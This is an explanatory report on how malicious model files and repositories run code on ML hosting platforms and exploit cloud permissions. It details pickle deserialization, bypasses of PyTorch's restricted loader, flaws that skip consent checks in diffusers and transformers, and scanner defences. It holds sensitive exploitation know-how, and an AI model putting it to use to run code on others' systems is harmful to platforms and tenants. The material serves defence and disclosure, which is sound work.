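# Attacks that combine malicious model files with cloud permission errors on machine learning platforms

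## What hosted machine learning platforms run, and with whose permissions

A hosted machine learning platform stores trained models, runs them, or does both, on computers that its customers do not own. A trained model is a set of files containing mostly weights, which are the numbers that training produced, along with a description of the model's structure and sometimes program code. A computer has to load these files into memory before it can use the model. Loading is harmless for most models, but some file formats let a file call functions while a program is reading it. The best known is pickle, Python's built-in storage format. A *malicious model* is a model file or repository built to run an attacker's code when a platform loads or deploys it.

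What that code can do depends on where it runs and what permissions it has there. In 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, uploaded an altered copy of the language model gpt2 to Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models, and used the code inside it to reach secrets of the cluster that was serving other customers. This was an *attack chain*, a sequence of weaknesses in which each gives the attacker what they need to exploit the next.

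### One model from upload to first answer

Suppose a company has trained a model that predicts which subscribers will cancel, and wants to serve it on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine learning platform (called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in Google's current documentation). In the process described in *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), a data scientist runs an upload command under a personal account. The command copies the files into a bucket, a named file store in the cloud. It then enters the model in the Model Registry, a catalogue that points to those files, but no program has loaded the model yet.

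When the scientist deploys the model, software takes over and needs its own identity. Cloud providers call this identity a *service account* or a *role*, and an administrator or the provider attaches cloud permissions to it. On Google Cloud, a *service agent* is a service account that Google manages so that one of its services can act in a customer's project, the unit that groups a customer's resources. The Vertex AI service agent reads the model's files from the bucket and loads them into the serving machines, which sit in a "tenant project" that Google owns and uses to host what the service needs.

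Google runs Kubernetes there, an open-source system for running software across many machines, and descriptions of nearly every documented attack use its terms. A *container* is an isolated process environment with its own files and libraries. A *pod* is the Kubernetes unit that holds one or more containers, a *node* is a machine that runs pods, and a *cluster* is a group of nodes managed together. The container in this example holds a model server. When the server starts, it rebuilds the program's objects from the stored file, a step called *deserialization*. The model then normally stays in memory until a request arrives, and the server returns its answer. A malicious model would run its code during deserialization, before anyone had asked it for a prediction.

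The prediction container runs under yet another identity. By default, according to Google Cloud, this is a service account that the platform manages and the customer cannot adjust. The account can read the model's files, and Google tells developers not to rely on it for anything else. That advice does not guarantee that the account can do nothing more, and Hadad used its credentials to read model files from other deployments in the same tenant project.

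Kubernetes adds identities for the pod and the node. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that every pod receives a service account that is valid inside the cluster, and that the system places the account's credentials in the pod unless an administrator turns this off. The default account can do almost nothing beyond discovering which functions the cluster offers. The node also has permissions, because its agent program must fetch work from the cluster's control plane (the software that manages the cluster) and report back. In a cloud, the node commonly holds a cloud role as well, and software on the node gets temporary credentials for that role from the *metadata service*, an address inside the machine. The scientist, the service agent, the container, the pod and the node may therefore all act under different identities, although the container only needs to read one set of files to serve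 this model.

### Four settings

A public model repository, such as the Hugging Face Hub, can store and distribute models without loading them. According to Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance*, owners can make their repositories private, and the company scans repository contents for malware and dangerous pickle files. If a user downloads and loads a malicious model, its code runs and does its damage on that user's machine, with that user's permissions.

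A shared *inference service* also loads the model and uses it to answer requests. When Wiz examined it, Hugging Face's Inference API let visitors try a model from the model's web page without installing anything. Any user could upload a model, and the platform would find computing resources for it. The provider's machines then run a stranger's file under the provider's identities, close to other customers' models. Each customer sharing this infrastructure is a *tenant*.

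Hugging Face also sells dedicated capacity for production use. *About Inference Endpoints* says that a prebuilt container combines a serving engine with weights from the Hub, and that Hugging Face starts, stops and scales the container. The machines are in the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, and customers cannot access the one that hosts their endpoint, according to Hugging Face's *FAQs*. Because Hugging Face is itself a customer of these three providers, it is harder to tell whose error caused a given weakness. Customers can make an endpoint public, protected or private, but these settings only control who may send it requests, not what the code inside can reach.

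On a managed platform inside a customer's cloud account, the customer supplies the storage and chooses many of the permissions while the provider operates the servers. Vertex AI belongs here, although its serving machines are in Google's own project. The counterpart at Amazon Web Services (AWS) is SageMaker AI. AWS's *Custom Inference Code with Hosting Services* gives the order of events:

1. SageMaker copies the model archive from S3, Amazon's file store, and unpacks it into a directory that the container can read but not change.
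2. It starts the container, whose processes run as root, the user with full rights inside it.
3. It checks repeatedly that the container responds, and abandons the launch if the container is not passing these checks within eight minutes.
4. It passes requests in and answers out.

SageMaker acts in the customer's account through an "execution role" that the customer creates. The role must also allow access to any other data that the container's code reads. A malicious model on SageMaker therefore starts with whatever permissions the role has. It would probably have difficulty reaching other companies' models, but it may be able to reach the customer's own files with a single request.

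The last setting is a self-run server, where an organisation installs the serving software on its own cluster and has no provider to guard against its errors. The model file may still come from a stranger on the Hub. KServe, an open-source model server for Kubernetes, uses two containers in a pod. One downloads the model and exits, and the other loads it and answers requests. For models in S3, KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with a saved model on S3* recommends tying a cloud role to the pod's service account, and offers stored user keys as the alternative. Kubernetes assigns a service account to the whole pod, so unless the operator configures it differently, the container that loads the file may still have the cloud role that only the download needed.

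### Why platforms run strangers' code

Platforms have to accept outside files to be useful to customers who train their own models. Those files could in principle contain only numbers, but a model often needs particular software to prepare its inputs or run an unusual structure. AWS and Hugging Face both advertise the ability to run customers' code. AWS lets customers add a folder of their own code to an ordinary model archive, along with a list of extra Python packages that the container installs at startup. Hugging Face's Spaces, which hosts whole applications, goes further and accepts a Dockerfile, the instructions for building a container.

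When Wiz did its research, Hugging Face flagged pickle files that its scanners judged dangerous but still let users run them on its infrastructure, because much of the community stored its models in that format. Refusing pickle files would have shut out many harmless models. Wiz treats an untrusted model as equivalent to untrusted code. This seems the right assumption for a provider, whose task then becomes containing whatever a file does rather than recognising bad files.

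### What separates one tenant from another

Sharing a cluster saves money, which matters when the machines have expensive graphics processors. Kubernetes has no built-in concept of a tenant. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* describes how operators separate tenants by combining several controls, each of which covers a different route between them.

Namespaces divide the cluster's objects into groups, and access rules determine which accounts may read or change the objects in each group. These rules matter most, because a tenant who can change another tenant's objects can also turn off the other protections. They do not restrict network traffic, and by default every pod can communicate with every other pod without encryption. Operators can limit which pods communicate by writing network policies, but these have no effect if the cluster's networking software does not support them.

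Containers also provide weaker isolation than virtual machines, because containers on a node share one operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, whereas each virtual machine has its own. A flaw in the shared kernel can let code escape its container and reach the node. The documentation therefore often recommends sandboxing untrusted code by running each pod in its own virtual machine or behind a substitute kernel that handles its requests. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* likewise says that operators who assume their tenants run untrusted code will probably need both strict network policies and sandboxed pods.

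Operators can reserve nodes for each tenant, so that an attacker who escapes from a container reaches only that tenant's workloads. But the reserved nodes still share a control plane, and according to the Kubernetes documentation, a skilled attacker could use the node agent's permissions to move to other tenants' nodes. Giving each tenant a separate cluster prevents this, but it is more expensive and takes more work to administer.

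All of these measures restrict what code can reach from where it runs. But a program can also present a credential to a storage service or control plane elsewhere and gain access. Code can therefore read another tenant's model through a normal request without escaping its container. Providers that run strangers' models have to both isolate the code and limit what its credentials permit.

### Mistakes, defaults and design flaws

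Errors in these arrangements are usually called *cloud misconfiguration*. *Misconfiguration of Software and Hardware*, a reference entry from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), draws on the US standards agency NIST and describes an "incorrect or suboptimal" component that may lead to vulnerabilities. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ranks misconfiguration and poor change control first among eleven leading cloud threats. It attributes misconfiguration to human error, lack of knowledge and failure to follow good practice when setting up resources. That explanation fits a careless administrator better than it fits cases where the administrator accepted the settings the provider offered, or where the provider's own software was wrong.

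A customer makes a mistake by granting more access than a task requires when a narrower option was available. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that its predefined roles "often contain more permissions than you need" and shows how to build a role that can request predictions from an endpoint but do nothing else to it. An administrator who gives software that only needs predictions full control of every model in the project has made this mistake, and can correct it without the provider's help.

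An insecure default is a setting that leaves a gap for customers who change nothing. Whether a default is insecure can be a matter of judgement. When a customer creates an execution role in the SageMaker console, AWS automatically attaches a policy called AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, whose permissions it describes as "fairly broad" in *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*. Among other things, the policy lets the role list all the buckets in the account and work with files that have "sagemaker" in their names. Registering a model for hosting requires only one S3 permission, to read objects, according to AWS's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors in SageMaker AI*. AWS documents that the default permissions are broad and explains how to reduce them, so one could call a role left this way the customer's mistake. Wiz used both terms for the setting that let its code obtain a node's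 identity on Amazon's Kubernetes service, calling it a "misconfiguration (/ insecure default)".

A design flaw can expose customers even when they follow the ordinary instructions. Hadad found one in the Python library that uploads models to Vertex AI. If the customer didn't name a bucket, the library generated a predictable name and checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. An attacker who had already created the bucket would receive the victim's model and could replace it with a malicious one before Google's service agent read it. Customers could avoid the problem by naming a bucket explicitly. Google fixed the library in two releases, in March and April 2026. The flaw is strictly a software vulnerability and only loosely a misconfiguration, but an attacker can use it at the same point in an attack chain. Customers can correct their own roles and override most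 defaults, but a flaw in the provider's code remains until the provider fixes it and customers install the new version.

### The general form of the chain

In these attacks, the model file runs code that finds a credential for something the model doesn't need. The credential may be in the pod or come from the metadata service, and it may give access to another customer's models, a company's training data or the control plane of the whole cluster. Gaining permissions beyond those first obtained is *privilege escalation*, and using one compromised system to enter others is *lateral movement*. An attacker may do either several times, since each new system can hold its own credentials. The attacker's *reach* from a given foothold is everything they can read or change from there. If the credential gives access only to the model's own files and the code can't escape the container, the attacker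 can still steal that model or falsify its answers, but this is a *single-stage compromise*, an attack whose harm comes from one weakness alone.

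## How loading a model can run code

The attacks in this report begin when a computer runs an uploader's code. Pickle makes this easy because a pickle file is a small program. Even if the weights are in a format that stores only numbers, a repository can also contain Python files, container images or configuration values that make a computer run the uploader's code.

### Pickle's instructions

A pickle file stores the steps for rebuilding an object rather than a copy of the object. Python follows these steps with a simple virtual machine (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PICKLEBALL*, 2025). The machine keeps its values on a stack, adding each new value to the top and taking values off the top when it needs them. Many instructions only put a number, a piece of text or a list on the stack. Others import a function by name from any Python library on the computer, or call that function with arguments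 from the stack. When the instructions end, the machine returns whatever is on top, and the program treats this as the loaded object.

Pickle supports function calls because some objects can't be rebuilt from stored values alone. A class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Pickle runs this method when it saves the object, and writes the function's name and arguments into the file. On loading, it calls the function and uses the result as the rebuilt object. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a model weights object that names a function to read the weights from another file. Pickle doesn't limit which function an object may name, and security researchers have warned about this publicly since 2011.

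### A file that prints a line

Suppose a programmer defines a class called Greeting. Its `__reduce__` method returns Python's `print` function and the text "Hello from the file". If the programmer saves a Greeting object, the file will contain these steps, leaving out some bookkeeping:

| Step | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imports `print` by name | the function |
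| 2 | Adds the text | the function, the text |
| 3 | Wraps the text as a set of arguments | the function, its arguments |
| 4 | Takes both off the stack, calls the function and adds its result | `None` |
| 5 | Stops and returns the top value | empty |

The line appears on the screen at step 4. `None` is Python's empty value, which `print` returns because it has no result to give.

A program might check that the loaded object is a model and reject anything else. It would reject `None`, but only after the line had appeared, because there is no object to check until the computer has carried out the file's instructions. The computer doesn't need a copy of the `Greeting` class, since the file refers only to `print`.

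An attacker would name a function that runs operating system commands, and those commands would have all the permissions of the loading program. The attacker can also put the call among instructions that rebuild a working model, so that the type check succeeds and the user sees nothing unusual.

Pickle has no step for approving calls, so whoever runs the loading function in effect agrees to everything in the file. On a hosted platform, the model server runs that function, so the decision rests with whoever chose the server's software and settings.

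### Joblib and PyTorch files

Many model formats are wrappers around pickle. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) traced the loading functions of machine learning libraries to see which eventually call pickle. They found 22 routes to pickle in five libraries: NumPy, joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo.

Joblib is a general-purpose Python library that people often use to store smaller statistical models. It can compress a file in several ways, and its loader decompresses the file before pickle reads the contents. Compression doesn't change the instructions in the file, so a malicious joblib file works the same way a malicious pickle does.

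PyTorch, the main framework for building models, adopted pickle as its official format in 2018. Its files, which often end in .pt or .pth, are archives that store the weights as raw numbers and use a pickle to record how they fit together. `torch.load`, the function that opens these files, has to follow the pickle's instructions to assemble the model. Before version 2.6, it followed them without restriction unless the user chose otherwise. Version 2.6 made restricted loading the default, but old malicious files are still dangerous to anyone who has an older PyTorch or turns the restriction off. Some libraries turn it off for their users. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a text-analysis library, does so because its models need functions that the restricted loader blocks.

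In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that about 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle models. Users downloaded the repositories with pickle models more than 2.1 billion times a month. This figure overstates how often anyone loads a pickle, because 1.7 billion of the downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, a format that stores only weights, and the counts don't show which file a program used. The 400 million or more monthly downloads of pickle-only repositories, which included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, are a better guide to how many people had no alternative. These counts are 21 months old, but downloads of pickle models were rising at the time, and Kellas and colleagues expected the risk to last for several more years.

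### Python files in the repository

Some models have a structure that the standard libraries don't include, so the uploader supplies Python code for it. In transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading language and other models, a configuration file can name the Python files that define the missing parts. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes malicious uploads that used this route and notes that the library runs these files before it reads any weights. Storing the weights in a safer format therefore doesn't stop the code from running.

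The user is supposed to decide whether a model repository's own code can run. Hugging Face's libraries have a `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default. If a repository needs its own code, the library stops with an error that links to the code and includes instructions for allowing it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes how this works in diffusers, the company's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The user has to judge a stranger's code, perhaps without being able to read it well, and if the user allows it, the code runs with all of the user's permissions.

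A framework can also turn the setting on for the user. Cherny (2026) reports in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* that the setting was permanently on in several import functions of NeMo, a framework companies use to build and adapt language models. Anyone who imported a Hugging Face model through those functions ran whatever Python code came with it, without seeing a warning. Cherny reported the flaw to NVIDIA in September 2025, and it became public in February 2026 as CVE-2025-33236, its number in a public catalogue of software flaws. Cherny doesn't list the affected versions and advises users to install the latest patched release. A hosting service that promises to run models with custom code also has to turn the setting on for its customers.

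### Container images

An uploader can also supply the whole environment in which a model runs, as a container image, which is a package of files from which the platform creates a container. The image holds the libraries, the serving program and often the model, along with a command that the platform runs at startup. This command runs before the server opens a model file, so it can run an attacker's code whatever the model's format. SageMaker accepts customers' own images, and Replicate, another hosting service, takes models packaged this way.

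An attacker who can submit a container image doesn't need a flaw in pickle or in any loading library, because the platform runs the image's program by design. If the platform builds the image from a Dockerfile, the uploader's instructions also run during the build. The build may run on a different machine and under a different identity than the deployed model.

Whoever deploys the image decides that its code may run. On a service open to the public, that person may be the attacker, so the important decision is the provider's choice to accept images. A company that deploys someone else's image inside its own account makes the decision itself, but with little information about what the image contains. An image can hold thousands of files, including compiled programs without their source code, and the company gets no equivalent of the error message that points a Hugging Face user to one Python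 file.

### Dataset loaders and configuration templates

Platforms load datasets as well as models. If a dataset has an unusual layout, its uploader may include a Python script to read it. A program that runs this script gives the uploader the same chance to run code as a malicious model would.

Templates are a less obvious way to run code. A template is text with gaps for a program to fill in, such as the one that arranges a conversation into the format a language model expects. Many template systems allow small expressions in the gaps, which the program evaluates as it fills in the text. This is harmless if the expressions can only handle text and simple values, but if they can access Python's own functions, the uploader can run code by writing what looks like a line of configuration.

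The developers of the program that processes the data decide whether it runs scripts and how tightly it restricts templates. The person who opens a dataset may never see a request for permission. On a hosting service, processing can begin as soon as someone uploads the files, without anyone opening the dataset. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses of this general kind.

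### Failures of PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch protects against malicious pickles with the setting `weights_only=True`. The loader then follows a pickle's instructions but blocks imports of any function outside a short approved list. PyTorch introduced the setting in version 1.13 and made it the default in 2.6.

Ji'an Zhou and Lishuo Song, security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, found a way around the approved list, which limits what a pickle can import. Their *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025) explains that the setting also accepted files in TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's computations as well as its weights. A TorchScript archive has a folder of Python source files next to its pickle files, according to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TCHST-301*. Flaws in the TorchScript engine let Zhou and Song run code despite the list. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a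 public database of flaws in open-source software, rates the problem as critical.

The flaw also undermined a fix in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. A malicious model could run code on the serving machine, so vLLM's developers turned on `weights_only`. Corgea's entry on CVE-2025-24357 reproduces their later warning that this did not solve the problem on older versions of PyTorch. Operators who had updated vLLM but not PyTorch were therefore still exposed.

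A later flaw, CVE-2026-24747, involved how the restricted loader handled memory. A PyTorch file states how many numbers each block of weights contains. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, which credits Zhou with the discovery, reports that the loader did not properly compare this figure with the amount of data in the archive. If the figure was too high, the program could read and write past the end of the memory it had set aside. The loader also accepted instructions meant for adding entries to a dictionary when the object was something else. Neither fault depends on importing a forbidden function, so the approved list didn't block them.

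After corrupting memory, an attacker still needs further steps to run their own code, whereas a pickle can call a function directly. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, therefore describes code execution as a potential result. Cherny goes further, claiming that a size mismatch of this kind leads to full compromise of the system. Cherny reported the mismatch to PyTorch in December 2025, and PyTorch closed the report as out of scope the following month. The mismatch appears to be one of the two faults fixed in version 2.10.0.

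PyTorch's general policy may explain the reply. The project's *SECURITY.md* tells users that "PyTorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It doesn't count the dangers it lists under that heading as vulnerabilities. That position is defensible for the developers of a general-purpose tool, but it fits poorly with `weights_only`, which many people use because they don't trust the file.

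At the 2026 Black Hat Asia conference, researchers used a malicious model file in a three-stage attack on a live installation of the search software OpenSearch, according to Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?*. They found that a TorchScript file could reach a memory flaw even with `weights_only` on. In July, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) described a flaw in a widely used collection of image models. The collection's loading code did not validate the contents of saved model files, so it could run an attacker's code.

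### Failures of the consent check

On July 27, 2026, Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran published an account of three catalogued flaws in diffusers. All three let a repository run its own code even though the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. The library checked for custom code while downloading a repository and stopped if it found any. A later part of the program searched again and ran any custom code it found without repeating the check, so code that only the second search found would run without the user's consent.

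CVE-2026-44827 arose when users left the custom "pipeline" setting empty, as most do. A pipeline is the code that coordinates a model's components. The later search still built a file name from the empty setting, which Python writes out as "None". If the repository contained a Python file with that name, the library ran it. The earlier check didn't build this name and didn't recognise the file as custom code. The file could also return a working pipeline, so the user would get the images they expected.

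CVE-2026-45804 arose because the library fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, and by default each request got the newest version. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could pass the check with a harmless configuration and then deliver one that pointed to malicious code. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of roughly 0.3 seconds, which existed only when the user did not already have a complete copy. The flaw is therefore nearly useless against a specific person, but the owner of a popular repository could still catch some downloads by making the change briefly and often.

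CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants that GitHub user Vancir reported. In one, the model and the pipeline came from different repositories, and the check looked for custom code in the wrong one. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder, so the library skipped the download step and the check inside it. Hugging Face fixed all of these flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads custom code, so the check can no longer miss code that the library then loads.

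In June 2026, Pluto, another security company, disclosed a worse flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372. *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces it to three design choices. The library copied every field of a downloaded configuration file into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use. One internal setting selects the code for attention, a central calculation in language models. If the value of this setting looked like a repository name, the library downloaded a Python package from that repository and imported it, which ran code in the package. Hugging Face's developers had protected the public version of the setting but overlooked the internal one. An attacker therefore needed to add only one line to a configuration file, and the victim saw no warning or request for consent.

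The number of people exposed is uncertain. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over roughly six months. But the flaw worked only on machines that also had the optional kernels package, which people downloaded about 1.7 million times in the same period. The smaller number is the better measure of exposure, although one download can end up on many machines. Pluto Security adds that servers with graphics processors were especially likely to have the package and are also likely to hold cloud credentials. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every earlier version of transformers as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range is more convincing because it identifies the release that introduced the vulnerable code. The fix stops downloaded configuration values from reaching that code and requires consent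 before the library loads an untrusted package, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

Even a user who reads the code before agreeing to run it may end up running different code. Zaban and Shani found that transformers sometimes fetched the newest version of a repository's code after the user had given permission. The library printed a warning about the change but ran the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged this flaw. A milder flaw, CVE-2026-80047, affects transformers versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1. These versions save a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for consent, but wait for consent before running it, according to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026). An attacker would need another weakness to run the saved file without consent.

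Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44827* names diffusers 0.37.0 as the release with the "None" flaw. The versions for the flaws that could let a model file or repository run code are:

| Flaw | Software | Affected versions | Repaired in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch | 2.5.1 and earlier | 2.6.0 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-24747 | PyTorch | all before 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 | NVD |
| Unsafe loading of saved models | PyTorch Image Models | before 1.0.26 | 1.0.26 | Zero Day Initiative |
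| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers | 0.37.0 | 0.38.0 | Rapid7 |
| CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers | before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 | Zaban and Shani |
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers with kernels | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | 5.3.0 | Pluto Security |

Hugging Face released the fixed version of transformers in March 2026, three months before Pluto Security publicly described the flaw. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly installations, or seven to eight million downloads. Pluto attributes the slow uptake partly to the release notes, which mentioned the fix in a single inconspicuous line.

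## Safe formats, restricted loaders and scanners

A platform can try to stop an attack at its first step by accepting only files that contain no instructions, by limiting the functions a pickle may call, or by inspecting files before loading them. It can also check who produced a file, which is separate from checking what the file contains.

### What a safetensors file contains

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a file with three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is structured text listing each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights) with its name, number type, shape, and the positions where its data starts and ends. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers.

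To load a tensor of 1,000 by 1,000 two-byte numbers, a program finds the tensor's entry in the header, goes to the starting position, reads two million bytes and treats them as numbers. No step imports or calls a function named in the file, so if an attacker writes a system command into the header as a tensor's name, the program treats it as a name and doesn't run it.

Code that reads safetensors files can still contain bugs, but the format's rules leave less room for them. The header can't exceed 100 MB, data for different tensors can't overlap, and the data section can't have gaps. The ban on gaps prevents anyone from making a file that is also valid in a second format, which two programs might interpret differently. Hugging Face estimated that the safetensors library had about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the software behind H5, an older format.

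Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid Trail of Bits to audit safetensors. The audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, though parts of the specification were imprecise, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Trail of Bits (2023) also listed missing checks on tensor positions and found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run arbitrary code. A converter has to read the old file before it can write the new one, so a platform that converts its users' uploads needs to isolate the converter as carefully as it would a model server.

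### What the format leaves exposed

Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. An uploader can still run code through accompanying Python files, a container image or configuration. Publishers often keep the old pickle after converting a model so that older software still works. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included an extra pickle recording the training settings, even though the original developers had released their weights in safetensors.

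The format also doesn't check whether anyone has tampered with the weights. An attacker can alter them so that the model gives false answers, but this doesn't let the attacker run code on the server, so it can't start the attack chains described here.

Pickle remains in use partly because it can store almost any Python object, including a model's custom parts, while safetensors stores arrays and short metadata. PyTorch also writes pickle by default, and converting a model can cause compatibility problems. In March 2025, more than 500 popular models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel were available only as pickles.

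Newer models use pickle much less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads each. Kellas and colleagues reported 44.9%, but they also included older repositories and identified formats by file extension alone, so the two figures don't directly measure a decline. The gap is still large enough to suggest that most publishers of new models no longer use pickle. The most popular pickle model in the newer group, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

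Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced in April that an independent foundation had taken over the format. Hugging Face is working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use safetensors to store models. That would remove a common reason for creating new pickles, but a service that promises to run its customers' existing models would still have to load old pickles.

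### Loading from an approved list

PyTorch's restricted loader looks up each function that a file names in a fixed table instead of importing it, and stops with an error if the name isn't there. According to comments in the source code of PyTorch's *weights only unpickler*, the table contains PyTorch's own data types, the functions that rebuild tensors and a few simple containers. The loader also limits which kinds of object a file can modify after creating them.

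This approach, called an *allowlist*, blocks dangerous functions that nobody has identified yet, but also harmless ones that nobody has approved. When PyTorch made the restricted loader the default, *BC-Breaking Change* warned developers that files containing whole model objects would stop loading, and that users would have to approve extra functions for some other files. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function outside the list.

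PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that when the restricted loader rejects a file, the user can turn the restriction off or approve the blocked function by name. The error message includes both options, with a warning to use them only if the source is trusted. PyTorch can list the unapproved functions in a file, but the list leaves out any types that the file constructs during loading. Many users would also struggle to judge whether the listed functions are safe.

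A framework's developers have often already decided whether to restrict loading. CERT/CC warns that PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training and deploying models, doesn't require restricted loading. Operators can override this decision with an environment variable that forces the restriction on every call to PyTorch's loading function. This setting seems sensible for a server that only needs weights, provided the operator accepts that some models will fail to load.

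According to PyTorch's documentation, a file can still exploit memory flaws in the loader or exhaust the computer's resources. A file can also load without trouble but produce an object that corrupts memory later, when the user's program works with it. PyTorch therefore ranks safetensors as the safer choice in its security policy.

### A separate list for each library

A single allowlist for all libraries leaves out entries that some of them need. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to generate a separate allowlist for each library from its source code, before anyone loads an untrusted file.

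Suppose a library defines a class `Model` with one attribute, a `Tensor`. PickleBall starts with `Model`, adds it to the list of permitted imports and queues the types of its attributes. It then reaches `Tensor`, whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall permits files to import and call this function, and queues the types of its arguments. It continues until the queue is empty. A function that runs system commands isn't added to the list, because rebuilding a `Model` never requires one.

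PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call. For the text-analysis library flair, a file may import 1,186 items but call only 62 of them. PickleBall's analysis can miss legitimate items because Python programs can add attributes to an object while they run. So when a file imports something that isn't on the import list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if a program tries to use it. Many models load this way because the missing item was only a training record.

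Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. A benign model counted as loaded only if it also produced the same output for a test input as it did when loaded without restrictions. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 benign ones, or 79.8%. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked all 84, but loaded only 157 benign models, or 62.3%. Producing a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and checking files against it added a median of 1.75% to loading time.

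Most of the improvement came from a few libraries. PyTorch's loader rejected all 18 flair models, while PickleBall loaded 17. Two image-recognition libraries in the YOLO family accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mainly because their models referred to library code by inconsistent names. An operator would therefore need to test the libraries its customers use.

PickleBall's perfect blocking score is weak evidence that it would stop attacks designed to defeat an approved list. The test contained few of them, because 82 of the 84 malicious models came from Hugging Face, where two existing scanners had already found them. Qin and colleagues later inspected one of the 84 and found it harmless, so the correct score is 83 out of 83, with one more false alarm. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. They acknowledge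 that an attacker might do harm by combining permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack.

An approved list also relies on each name still referring to the original code. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes an attack on this assumption. The victim installs the attacker's package, which replaces a standard Python component on PyTorch's list. When the victim then loads the model, the component's name is still approved, so the loader runs the attacker's code. PyTorch's loader stopped only 39 of 1,000 models that used this method.

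The result matters to anyone who treats a successful restricted load as evidence that a file is safe. It is less useful for getting into a machine, because a victim who installs the attacker's package has already put the attacker's code there. A repository can list required packages in a text file for users to install, but Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 such files in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face. If a platform installed listed packages automatically, the attacker would not have to persuade anyone to install them.

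### How scanners judge a file

Most model scanners read a pickle's instructions without running them, then compare the functions it imports with a list. ModelScan, an open-source scanner, uses a *denylist* of functions its developers consider dangerous. Only a few of Python's built-in functions run code directly, but some of the thousands of library functions call a dangerous function internally. If a pickle imports one of these, a scanner that looks only for the dangerous function's name won't find it in the file.

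Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and reports anything outside it. Since it never runs the model, a false alarm doesn't stop the model from loading, but someone has to review the report. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines an allowlist and a blocklist and leaves users to judge functions that are on neither. Liu and colleagues expect users who see many harmless warnings to stop reading them. Some exploitable functions also have ordinary-sounding names.

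ModelTracer loads a model and monitors its system calls, such as those that start a program or open a network connection. It has to be run in an isolated environment because loading a malicious model can run the attacker's code. It also can't detect behaviour that doesn't occur during the test.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, examines how a file uses each function. For example, attackers can use `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, to reach something dangerous, but many YOLO models use it to fetch a normal part of the model. All three established scanners in their study flagged these harmless models because they contained `getattr`.

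DITTO lets the machine learning framework open the file as usual, then intercepts the pickle before its instructions run. It works through the instructions and puts a symbolic placeholder wherever the file would import, call or change something sensitive. The placeholders record where each value came from and what happened to it. DITTO then discards the routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90% on average. A language model reads the rest, classifies the file as either only rebuilding a model or doing something else, and explains the classification.

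### What the scanner tests found

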